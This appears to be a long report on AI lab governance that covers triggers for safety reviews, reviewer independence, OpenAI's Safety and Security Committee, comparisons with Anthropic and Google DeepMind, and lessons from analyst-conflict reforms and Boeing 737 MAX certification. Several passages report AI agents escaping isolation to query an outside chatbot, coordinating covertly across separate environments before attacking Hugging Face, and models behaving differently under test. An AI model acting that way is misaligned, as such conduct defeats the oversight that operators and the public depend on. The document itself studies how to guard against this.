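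The right interval is hard to choose. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, fully emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. It argues that a threefold or even smaller increase could therefore change a model's risks. A compute trigger also misses changes that need hardly any computing power, such as letting a model send email, which requires no training.

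A company can instead trigger a review whenever a model gains users, tools or permissions. This rule is the easiest to check because it depends on access records rather than opinions of the model. It would have covered the Indian test, Grok's image tools and the start of staff use at OpenAI, but not the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's behaviour for existing users. Permission to read a calendar would also trigger the same review as permission to spend money, unless the company grades permissions by the damage they could do.

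Each trigger misses something the others would catch, so a company should probably use all of them and hold a review if any one applies.

Even then, if a company compares each version only with the one before, a model can change a great deal over a year without any single update looking important. Comparing each version with the last one that passed a review solves this. A fixed date for the next review also helps, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that, under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. At the pace of OpenAI's announcements in October 2026, six months could include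 a dozen or more changes, so a fixed date works better as a backstop than as the main trigger for a review.

This also applies to less advanced models. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, mainly discussed systems that classify or predict, such as software for screening job applicants. They argued that auditors should examine these systems both before and after launch, because companies regularly retrain them once they are in use. They also suggested matching the depth and cost of an audit to the risk.

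### Naming who decides, and what they must see

Company rules are sometimes vague about who has to approve a transition. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" will approve its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule lists three councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so it's unclear which of them must agree. OpenAI's November scheme has a similar weakness, because its Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decision at each stage. If the group must check some decisions, the company should say which.

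Under the much firmer September guidelines, several senior leaders review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them can veto the run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists them as the head of the research department or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. By contrast, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendation.

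Senior leaders can't review every update. For a small change, one reviewer from outside the product team may be enough. In each case, the company needs to decide what happens if nobody responds to the review request, and the safe rule is that the model stays in its current phase.

The evidence has to match the phase transition under review. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". A safety case for 50 trained employees using a model under supervision therefore doesn't cover use by the public, and the company has to write a new one for release.

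For training runs, OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence about how the company trains the model to be aligned, isolates it, and monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, pointing out any flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must reply. 卜 adds that auditors should have enough access to check the safety case themselves. Dissent reports would be useful at other gates too, because they make finding faults somebody's job. The expert testers at OpenAI who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off in April 2025 had no such standing.

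The evidence should come from more than one kind of test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately try to bring out bad behaviour. Fixed tests are easy to repeat, so they suit small updates. But they cover only risks somebody has thought of, and a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Before staff use a long-running model, the reviewers should also ask for trials that last about as long as the real work.

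### Deciding in advance when to reverse

The company should write down in advance what would make it withdraw an approval, because it will be reluctant to withdraw one once staff or customers depend on the model. Under the September guidelines, it must have a plan for pausing every affected training run if it discovers something that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

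An incident eight days before the guidelines came out suggests that acknowledging an alert shouldn't be enough to prevent an automatic pause. On 20 September, an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. An automatic pause for unacknowledged alerts wouldn't have helped, because someone was already looking at this one.

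A rule that OpenAI had announced in August is better suited to the problem. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output in under a minute, so most of the delay in a future incident will probably come from people deciding whether to do so.

Stopping a faulty model may not undo its effects, because the company may have already used it to write training data for other models or to grade their answers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI wants to be able to trace all such uses and remove the results if necessary. A company can do this only if it kept records from the start.

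Restoring access is a new decision, and it can be made in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI checked research workloads one by one and let some resume while others waited for further changes.

### A hypothetical year of 20 transitions

A hypothetical company has 20 transitions in one year: 1 new base model, 3 permission increases, 4 product adaptations and 12 monthly updates. For simplicity, the new base model is counted once, although its auditors must report before staff use it and again before its public release.

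The company uses these triggers:

- It commissions a **full audit** by an outside body for a new base model, for any permission that lets a model change important systems or spend money without a person approving each action, and for any change that weakens a safeguard against severe misuse.
- It holds an **internal review** for any other new permission or product, for any update that changes what the model is rewarded for in training, and for any update that worsens a safety score by three percentage points or more compared with the previous version.
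- It **logs** everything else, along with the results of its standard tests.

| Transitions | Full audit | Internal review | Logged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 new base model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 permission increases | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 product adaptations | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 updates | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total: 20** | **4** | **6** | **10** |

Two of the permission increases need audits because one lets a coding agent change the company's servers and the other lets a consumer assistant make purchases. The third doesn't need one because it only lets the assistant read a calendar. The version adapted for security researchers needs an audit because it answers requests that the public version refuses. The tutoring, legal and customer-support adaptations get internal reviews. The April and September updates also get internal reviews because both add rewards based on users' ratings.

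Suppose one of the safety scores is the share of test tasks in which the model does something without permission. It starts the year at 2%. Each of the ten logged updates raises it by one point, and the two reviewed updates leave it unchanged. By December it is 12%, although no update reached the three-point trigger.

The company could fix this by comparing each update with the last version that passed a review. The March update, which brought the score to 5%, would then trigger a review. The April and September reviews would each reset the comparison, so the July and December updates would trigger reviews too. The company would have three extra internal reviews in the year if it did nothing to bring the score down.

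To compare the workload under different rules, suppose a full audit takes 30 working days of reviewers' time, an internal review takes 5, and a log entry takes half a day.

| Rule | Full audits | Internal reviews | Logged | Working days |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original triggers | 4 | 6 | 10 | 155 |
| Looser: audit only new base models | 1 | 9 | 10 | 80 |
| Stricter: audit every new permission and product as well | 8 | 2 | 10 | 255 |
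| Original triggers, but compare updates with the last reviewed version | 4 | 9 | 7 | 168.5 |

The looser rule saves almost half the time, but no outsider examines the agent that can change the company's servers. The stricter rule adds 100 days, spent auditing the calendar permission and three fairly ordinary products, and still misses the gradual rise from 2% to 12%. Changing the comparison catches that rise in March and adds only 13.5 days. With these 20 transitions, changing the comparison would still add less time than the stricter rule as long as a full audit took at least twice as long as an internal review.

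## Separating the teams that build, judge and release

Once a company knows which phase transitions need a review, it has to choose the reviewers and decide what happens if they withhold approval. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update but had no power to block its release. Internal separation gives that power to people who neither built the model nor gain from its launch. Banks and aircraft makers tried versions of this separation long before AI companies did.

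### The three lines model in an AI company

Most listed companies use the three lines model to divide responsibility for risk, and it is especially popular in finance. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how the model works and recommends it to AI developers.

The first line is the teams that make and sell the product, who remain ultimately responsible for its risks. The second line gives those teams expert help, but also monitors and challenges them. The third line, internal audit, stays out of daily operations, is independent of senior management, and tells the board whether the company's risk management works.

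An AI company could assign its main functions as follows.

| Function | Line | Main job at a review gate |
|---|---|---|
| Training | First | Builds the model, repairs faults and reports what it knows about them |
| Product | First | Adapts the model and proposes how and when to launch it |
| Safety evaluation | First when helping to improve the model, second when judging it | Tests the model and reports the results |
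| Security | First when running the company's defences, second when judging them | Tests whether the model could escape or outsiders could steal it |
| Risk oversight | Second | Weighs all the evidence and approves or refuses |
| Internal audit | Third | Checks later whether everyone followed the rules, and reports to the board |

Safety evaluation and security are hard to assign to one of these teams. A tester who spends a month helping researchers remove a fault and then certifies that it is gone is judging their own work. A large company can avoid this by employing two groups of testers, one to help researchers and one to judge the models, while a small company can rotate its testers so that whoever helped with one model judges a different one. Alignment researchers belong with the builders because they change how the model behaves, even though their purpose is safety.

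OpenAI's published arrangements cover only part of this table. The OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) provides for legal and compliance reviews of whether staff follow the company's risk procedures, but doesn't mention an internal audit unit that reports to the board.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. The three lines model also leaves each company to decide who has the final say when the overseers and the builders disagree, which is probably the most important decision for an AI launch.

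### What makes a reviewer independent

A safety evaluator who reports to the head of research depends on someone whose model is waiting for approval. Reporting to a separate head of safety is better, but that person usually reports to the chief executive, who also oversees research and product. The head of safety therefore needs to be able to bypass the chief executive. For example, the board could meet the head of safety regularly in private and keep for itself the sole right to dismiss them.

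The reviewers' power can also vary. They may only give advice, which management can ignore. They may hold a veto, which works only if they use it in time. Or the company may require their consent, so that the model cannot move forward until they give it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a decision.

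That rule reflects a reasonable worry that someone who discovers a dangerous fault at night would have to wait for a committee before withdrawing the model. A company can instead prevent this delay by letting management restrict a model on its own, while requiring the reviewers' consent to expand access.

Reviewers also need money and computing power that the teams they review can't take away. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If that means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, switching it off would free a sixth of the total, so a product team short of machines would have a reason to want it off.

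The company should set aside a stated number of hours on a stated type of chip before the year begins, rather than promise a share of its computing power. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly didn't receive the share it was promised. The company should report actual use to the board and ask the board's permission before cutting the allocation.

A company can easily stop tying a reviewer's bonus to launches or revenue, but reviewers who own shares still lose money if a refusal lowers the company's value. This matters more at a company preparing to sell its shares to the public, as OpenAI is. Paying reviewers more in cash would help, as would making them sell shares on a fixed schedule. Rewarding them for each refusal would make them refuse too often. It would be better to review their approvals and refusals after a year and judge whether the evidence at the time justified them.

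The hope of promotion can also influence a reviewer who wants to return to research and doesn't want to make enemies there. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, and the leadership they advise decides whether to reappoint them. A longer fixed term would make it safer for members to disagree with leadership, particularly if only the board could end the term early.

Someone has to be able to overrule reviewers who refuse to approve a model, because reviewers can be wrong. Whoever does so should record the reviewers' objections, the evidence against them, and who accepts the remaining risk. This record should reach the board before the model moves to the next phase, so that the board can still intervene.

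In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the group's recommendation. The company also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework's appendix on decision-making doesn't require leadership to explain in writing why it rejected the group's advice.

A dispute in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a written record helps. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that an expert witness on non-profit governance, asked to assume this was true, said a board could not accept such conduct. If OpenAI had required a signed exemption for every model that skipped review, anyone could have settled the dispute by checking for one.

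### Separating decisions without hiding information

Builders shouldn't vote on whether their own model goes ahead, but they should usually see what the reviewers find. A company that stops the two groups from talking may protect the reviewers' judgement but leave faults unfixed.

The weeks before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 show how dangerous scattered information can be. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by members of two advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, sets out the sequence. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on unrelated tasks in supposedly separate environments were communicating on an improvised message board. The team didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to an evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal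 server on 4 July. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

It isn't public whether anyone saw all of these warnings together. A risk overseer who had seen them all would have had a strong reason to halt the evaluation. Rules that kept each team's findings secret from the others would have made it less likely that an overseer saw them all.

Some information should stay restricted. Builders who know the exact test questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Few people need to see detailed instructions for making a weapon, even if a model produced them during a test. Employees who report misconduct may need anonymity, and Schuett suggests that they could contact internal audit.

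Testers can share failures with the builders and still keep a fair test if they hold some back. Suppose they find 40 requests that make a model behave dangerously. They give the builders 20 and keep the other 20 secret. If the repaired model handles all 20 requests the builders saw but fails on 15 of the others, the builders have probably fixed the examples without fixing the underlying fault. The testers can then share some of the remaining failures and find new ones for the next attempt.

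### Four arrangements, from weakest to strongest

**A named safety owner** is the cheapest arrangement, because it may need only one senior employee and a few staff. It prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else is responsible. But the owner may leave, have another job that conflicts with this one, or lack the power to refuse.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), Dylan Scandinaro led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, for about five months in 2026 before moving to work on self-improving AI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of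 safety.

**A separate reporting line** is stronger because the reviewers no longer work for the people they review. The company has to hire more experts, some of whom will repeat the builders' work, and launches will take longer. Reviewers may also lose touch with the technology. The most likely failure is that a chief executive who wants to launch overrules the head of safety. OpenAI's arrangement is a partial example. The subject leaders share a head of safety, but The Next Web also reports that the company moved safety back into its research organisation in July.

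**A board committee with power to halt** can overrule the chief executive. Its direct cost is modest compared with an AI company's other spending, but it needs its own staff, access to records and enough time to read them. Without these, it will know only what management chooses to tell it. In 2022, for example, OpenAI's directors didn't know about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

The committee's members can also lose their seats. Investors in a start-up commonly take seats on its board, as Fan and Nguyen explain, and can use them to influence who runs the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees demanded that the directors resign. Only one of the previous directors, Adam D'Angelo, was on the new board that OpenAI announced when Altman returned. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring a safety committee. This would stop a company from abolishing the committee, but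 wouldn't stop staff and investors from forcing its members out.

**A separate legal entity** can have its own directors, lawyers, money and legal duties, so the company can't simply reorganise it. This is the most expensive arrangement and the slowest to set up. The company and the entity must agree on what information the entity receives and which decisions need its approval. In an emergency, they may disagree about who is in charge.

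Legal separation does little if the same people run both organisations. OpenAI Ireland Limited is a separate company whose directors oversee severe risks for the purposes of EU rules, but it is also part of OpenAI. A financial stake can create a conflict too. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business, owns a stake in it worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. Stopping an important release could reduce the value of the Foundation's own endowment.

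The ranking therefore assumes that each body has the staff and powers it needs. A well-informed board committee would do more good than a separate entity with no staff. The arrangements also work best together, because a committee that meets only occasionally needs a safety owner to bring it problems and independent testers to investigate them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a separate legal entity from the business. The committee can require the business to reduce risks, including by halting a release. In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring the business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. When the corporation's directors make decisions about safety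 and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said it had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it exercised its authority.

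This testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than receive reports, but weaker evidence that it could win a serious dispute. OpenAI hasn't revealed when the committee made the two requests, which models they concerned, or how long the delays lasted. A two-day wait for a test result and a two-month wait for a new safeguard would both count as delays. The lack of pushback may mean management respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything very costly. There is no public example of the committee ordering a halt against the chief executive's wishes.

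It may also lack the independence and resources for such a dispute. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only Foundation director who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint another. It had recently added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the business.

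The corporation must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, but the agreement setting out that support is secret, as is the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. Outsiders therefore can't tell which decisions count as safety and security matters, or whether every major release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee vetoes it. That difference matters a great deal for directors who have other jobs.

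OpenAI's older documents add to the uncertainty. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which predates the restructuring, describes the committee as part of OpenAI's board and gives it "visibility into processes", while the board itself may reverse decisions. The Frontier Governance Framework is newer, but it refers readers to the same appendix for how deployment decisions work. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which gave it a chance to correct this.

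A reviewer can also lose influence if someone else changes the rules. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, several senior officials can propose changes, and OpenAI's legal department oversees the process. The company presents material changes to the committee "for oversight" and publishes its reasons within 30 days. Requiring the committee's approval for any change that weakens a rule would be safer, since management could otherwise avoid a refusal by lowering the standard.

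### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model could proceed. If they approved it, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This is a weaker check than requiring the board's approval, but it at least gives the board time to object.

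In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan understood the models and was senior enough to be heard, but he was also helping to lead the research he had to judge. A company that wants both expertise and independence could keep such a person as an adviser and require someone else's consent.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's board. When Anthropic announced it in 2023, the Trust had five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangement was meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years.

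The Trust can influence every part of the company by electing directors, but this is a slow way to stop a particular release. The model might already be public by the time the trustees have replaced a director and the new board has met.

Anthropic has since given the Trust a more direct role in some decisions. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company may partly justify going ahead by pointing to marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what other companies' models already create. Both the board and the Trust must approve such decisions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The latest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

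OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are useful, but the framework doesn't specifically require the board to approve the change. It would be sensible to require outside approval here, because a company under commercial pressure can almost always find a competitor that seems more reckless.

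The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* notes that Anthropic also committed early on to have its board approve changes to its framework. That is a firmer commitment than presenting the changes for oversight.

Senior managers run at least two of the three councils named in Google DeepMind's approval rule. In April 2025, the company said its co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Both are senior enough to slow a launch, but they also belong to the management that wants to build and release models.

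| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The chief executive or a person they designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2024 rules | One or more internal councils |
| Who outside management has a formal role | A Foundation committee that can halt releases | The board and the Trust, which must approve decisions based partly on marginal risk | Nobody named in the published rule |
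| Main weakness | The committee has few visible resources, and most Foundation directors also govern the business | The Trust's broadest power, electing directors, works slowly | It is unclear whose refusal would be final |

On paper, OpenAI has given an outside body the clearest power to stop a release. Anthropic's trustees appear to have fewer financial conflicts. Google DeepMind may have effective private procedures, but its published rule gives outsiders the least reason to believe anyone could stop a launch against management's wishes.

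### The case for keeping safety work with the builders

The main objection to internal separation is that safety work is best done by the people building the model. They know its weaknesses and can fix them immediately. A separate team may learn of a fault late, misunderstand it, or write a report that nobody reads. The Next Web makes this argument about the reported changes at OpenAI, and adds that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for the same reason.

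Later events also complicate the case against OpenAI. In August, soon after it reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, the company slowed work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. The Next Web points out that something inside the company could still stop a model, though OpenAI hadn't disclosed who made the decision.

This is a strong argument for putting safety specialists in the building teams, but not for letting those teams approve their own work. A cyber specialist can work alongside the engineers, design the tests and help fix the problems the tests reveal. Someone outside the team can then decide whether the results are good enough. The company keeps most of the benefit of close cooperation and loses only the time the extra decision takes.

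The approver may come to rely on the specialists' account of their own work, so the approver needs access to the raw results, enough expertise to question them, and time to repeat some of the tests. Builders may also become less careful because they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. The three lines model addresses this by keeping builders responsible for the risk even after someone else has approved the release.

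If a company divides safety work by subject, its biology and cyber specialists may each find a model acceptable while neither considers what it could do with both sets of abilities. At least one reviewer has to see all the results and be able to refuse release based on them together.

The hypothetical company in the previous section could apply this separation to its coding agent, which is about to gain permission to change the company's servers. The engineers write the safety case. Specialists working alongside them run 200 trials and keep complete records. A risk officer from outside the team picks 20 of them at random and has them repeated, then reads the outside auditor's report. If the repeated trials reveal a dangerous action that is missing from the original records, the specialists must investigate and run all 200 trials again.

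The agent can't use its new permission until the risk officer consents. The chief executive may ask the board committee to overrule a refusal, but has to give written reasons, and the agent keeps its old permissions until the committee answers.

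## What separation achieved in investment banking and aircraft certification

A risk officer who can refuse a launch is still paid by the company that wants to launch. Wall Street banks and Boeing both relied on employees with this kind of conflict of interest, and both arrangements failed badly enough that US authorities redesigned them. The banks' analysts told the public which shares to buy, including shares the banks earned fees for selling, and engineers employed by Boeing certified its aircraft on the government's behalf.

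### The conflict on Wall Street and the 2003 settlement

An investment bank earns fees by helping companies sell new shares or buy other companies. Its research analysts advise investors on whether to buy, hold or sell shares in those companies. A "sell" rating can cost the bank its next fee, so bankers want favourable research. In the late 1990s they could reward analysts for it.

In April 2003, ten of the largest US investment firms settled charges over this conflict with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), the regulators alleged that all ten had let bankers improperly influence analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. They also accused three of the firms, Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney, of publishing fraudulent research.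 The firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The payments came to $1,387.5 million, made up of $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered gains, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup, paid the most, $400 million.

The firms also had to reorganise:

- An analyst's pay could no longer depend, even indirectly, on banking revenue, and bankers lost their say in analysts' performance reviews.
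- Senior management set the research budget without advice from the bankers.
- Research managers alone decided when to stop covering a company.
- Analysts could not help to win banking business or to market a new share issue.
- The two departments moved physically apart and could communicate only in specified circumstances.

Most of these rules address pressures that safety reviewers at AI companies also face, through pay, budgets and careers. But the settlement went beyond internal separation. For five years, each firm had to supply its customers with research from at least three independent firms, and an independent consultant had the final say in buying it. Each firm also had to publish its analysts' past ratings. Any study of the settlement therefore measures the combined effect of separation, independent research and disclosure.

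### Whether the recommendations improved

Analysts had become less optimistic before the settlement took effect. *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) tracked US brokers' outstanding ratings. "Buy" ratings peaked at 74% of the total in mid-2000 and fell to 42% by June 2003, while "sell" ratings rose from 2% to 17%. The study attributes the change at least partly to a 2002 rule that made brokers publish how many of their ratings fell into each category. Share prices also collapsed in those years, which should have made honest analysts less optimistic too.

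Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that between February 1996 and June 2003, "buy" recommendations from research firms with no banking business earned about eight percentage points a year more than those from investment banks. The gap was concentrated after the market peaked, especially among companies that had recently issued shares. This suggests that banks were slow to downgrade companies whose prospects had worsened. In *Analysts’ Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023) found that before the new rules, analysts in both the US and the European Union were more optimistic about newly listed companies when their own firms had managed the share sale.

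*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) is the study most directly relevant to separation. It compares recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules, and distinguishes "affiliated" analysts, whose employers had a banking relationship with the company they were rating. Before the rules, affiliated analysts were more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations. Afterwards they were no more likely to do so, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

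This result is discouraging for AI companies because a safety reviewer's most important job is to refuse unsafe models, and the analysts were still reluctant to give bad news after the reforms. A company that checks only whether its reviewers have stopped exaggerating a model's safety could miss their reluctance to refuse it.

Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations as a whole became less informative, meaning that share prices moved less when analysts published them. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative.

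Part of the loss may reflect the new mix of ratings. A "sell" rating is a weaker warning when 17% of ratings are "sell" than when only 2% are. Many brokers also replaced a five-level scale with a three-level one, so analysts could no longer rate a favourite share above a merely good one. Separation may have contributed too, if analysts had been learning useful information from the bankers. The results don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

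Analysts soon found another way to single out their favourites, by calling some of them "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that these companies were more likely to be clients of the analyst's bank, but were also better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations. Large institutions could tell the good top picks from the bad ones, while individual investors could not. The conflict of interest had partly moved to a label that the settlement's drafters had not anticipated. AI reviewers could similarly approve a model "with conditions" whenever a refusal would be awkward.

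The original problem may also have been smaller than the regulators believed. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that share prices and trading volumes responded as if investors already discounted conflicted advice, even during the late-1990s bubble. Share performance in the year after a revised recommendation was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict. But this correction depends on sceptical professionals trading against bad advice. Nobody trades on an AI company's internal safety approvals, so nothing comparable would correct a biased approval.

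It is hard to say what separation achieved by itself because other reforms arrived at about the same time. Madureira (2004) explains in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* that the settlement covered only the ten big firms, while new rules from the industry's own regulators covered every brokerage. Together, these changes probably made analysts less likely to flatter companies but did much less to encourage them to criticize.

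### What remains of the settlement

The settlement's terms no longer apply. A court removed or changed some of them in 2010. In 2015 the SEC approved Rule 2241 from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. The rule applies similar restrictions across the industry. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) announced in December 2025 that the agency had consented to end the remaining terms, and the court then approved this.

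Cook, who runs FINRA and is defending its own rule, argues in *Time to Move On* that ending the settlement removed little protection. Under FINRA's Rule 2241, bankers still can't review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and the rule covers more than 250 firms that the settlement never did. One of the settlement's terms required a chaperone for every communication between bankers and analysts, but firms now decide when they need one. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, has criticised the end of the settlement, which he thinks was still needed to prevent tainted research.

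Cook's best evidence is a share offering that several banks competed for in 2014. Analysts at some of the settling firms, and one at a firm outside the settlement, improperly helped to solicit the business. FINRA punished them all under its own rules. So the settlement's terms didn't prevent misconduct, although they may have made it rarer.

Separation may also have made research harder to fund. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda, in a statement published by Mondo Visione, blames the settlement for a "chilling effect" on coverage of smaller companies. Cook agrees that coverage has shrunk but says there were several causes. AI companies will probably have similar trouble funding safety evaluation, because it earns no revenue.

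### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before US airlines can use it. It has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking, because they know the aircraft well and the FAA has limited staff. Under an older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Organization Designation Authorization, a programme created in 2005, gave the authority to manufacturers instead, and Boeing could then appoint and manage its own representatives.

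The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing in practice. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives. The FAA office overseeing them had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives. The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

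The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had surveyed its representatives in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of the more than 520 respondents, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to Boeing and to the FAA. In addition, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting pressure.

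Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report pressure. That isn't very reassuring if almost a third were worried about doing so. But the survey covered perceptions of pressure across Boeing's programmes and doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision about the MAX. If there were as many representatives in 2016 as the investigators later counted, only about a third of them answered.

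In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on its representatives, according to an inspector general's report cited by Claims Journal (2020).

### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Pressure was only part of the problem. Some representatives noticed dangers or raised concerns, but the information reached only their colleagues. In a flight simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew about this between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

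In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it later did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Boeing made minor adjustments but found no real violation of a requirement, and the FAA never heard about the concern.

Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound unremarkable. According to a 2013 company record, calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing has responded that the meeting's participants agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says that, according to the record, they agreed to use it only internally.

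The new structure made these silences more likely. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the representatives and the FAA's experts, partly so that fewer questions would reach the agency. An international review found that this prevented the representatives from communicating concerns freely. Many of the engineers also worked for manufacturers under the older system, which created a conflict of interest, but they dealt directly with the regulator.

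Some of the failures happened at the FAA rather than at Boeing. In at least two cases, involving the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, FAA managers rejected their own experts' safety advice in ways that suited Boeing. In a later survey, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation replied. A company's reviewers gain little by reporting a problem to the regulator if the regulator's managers then side with the company.

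### What changed after the crashes

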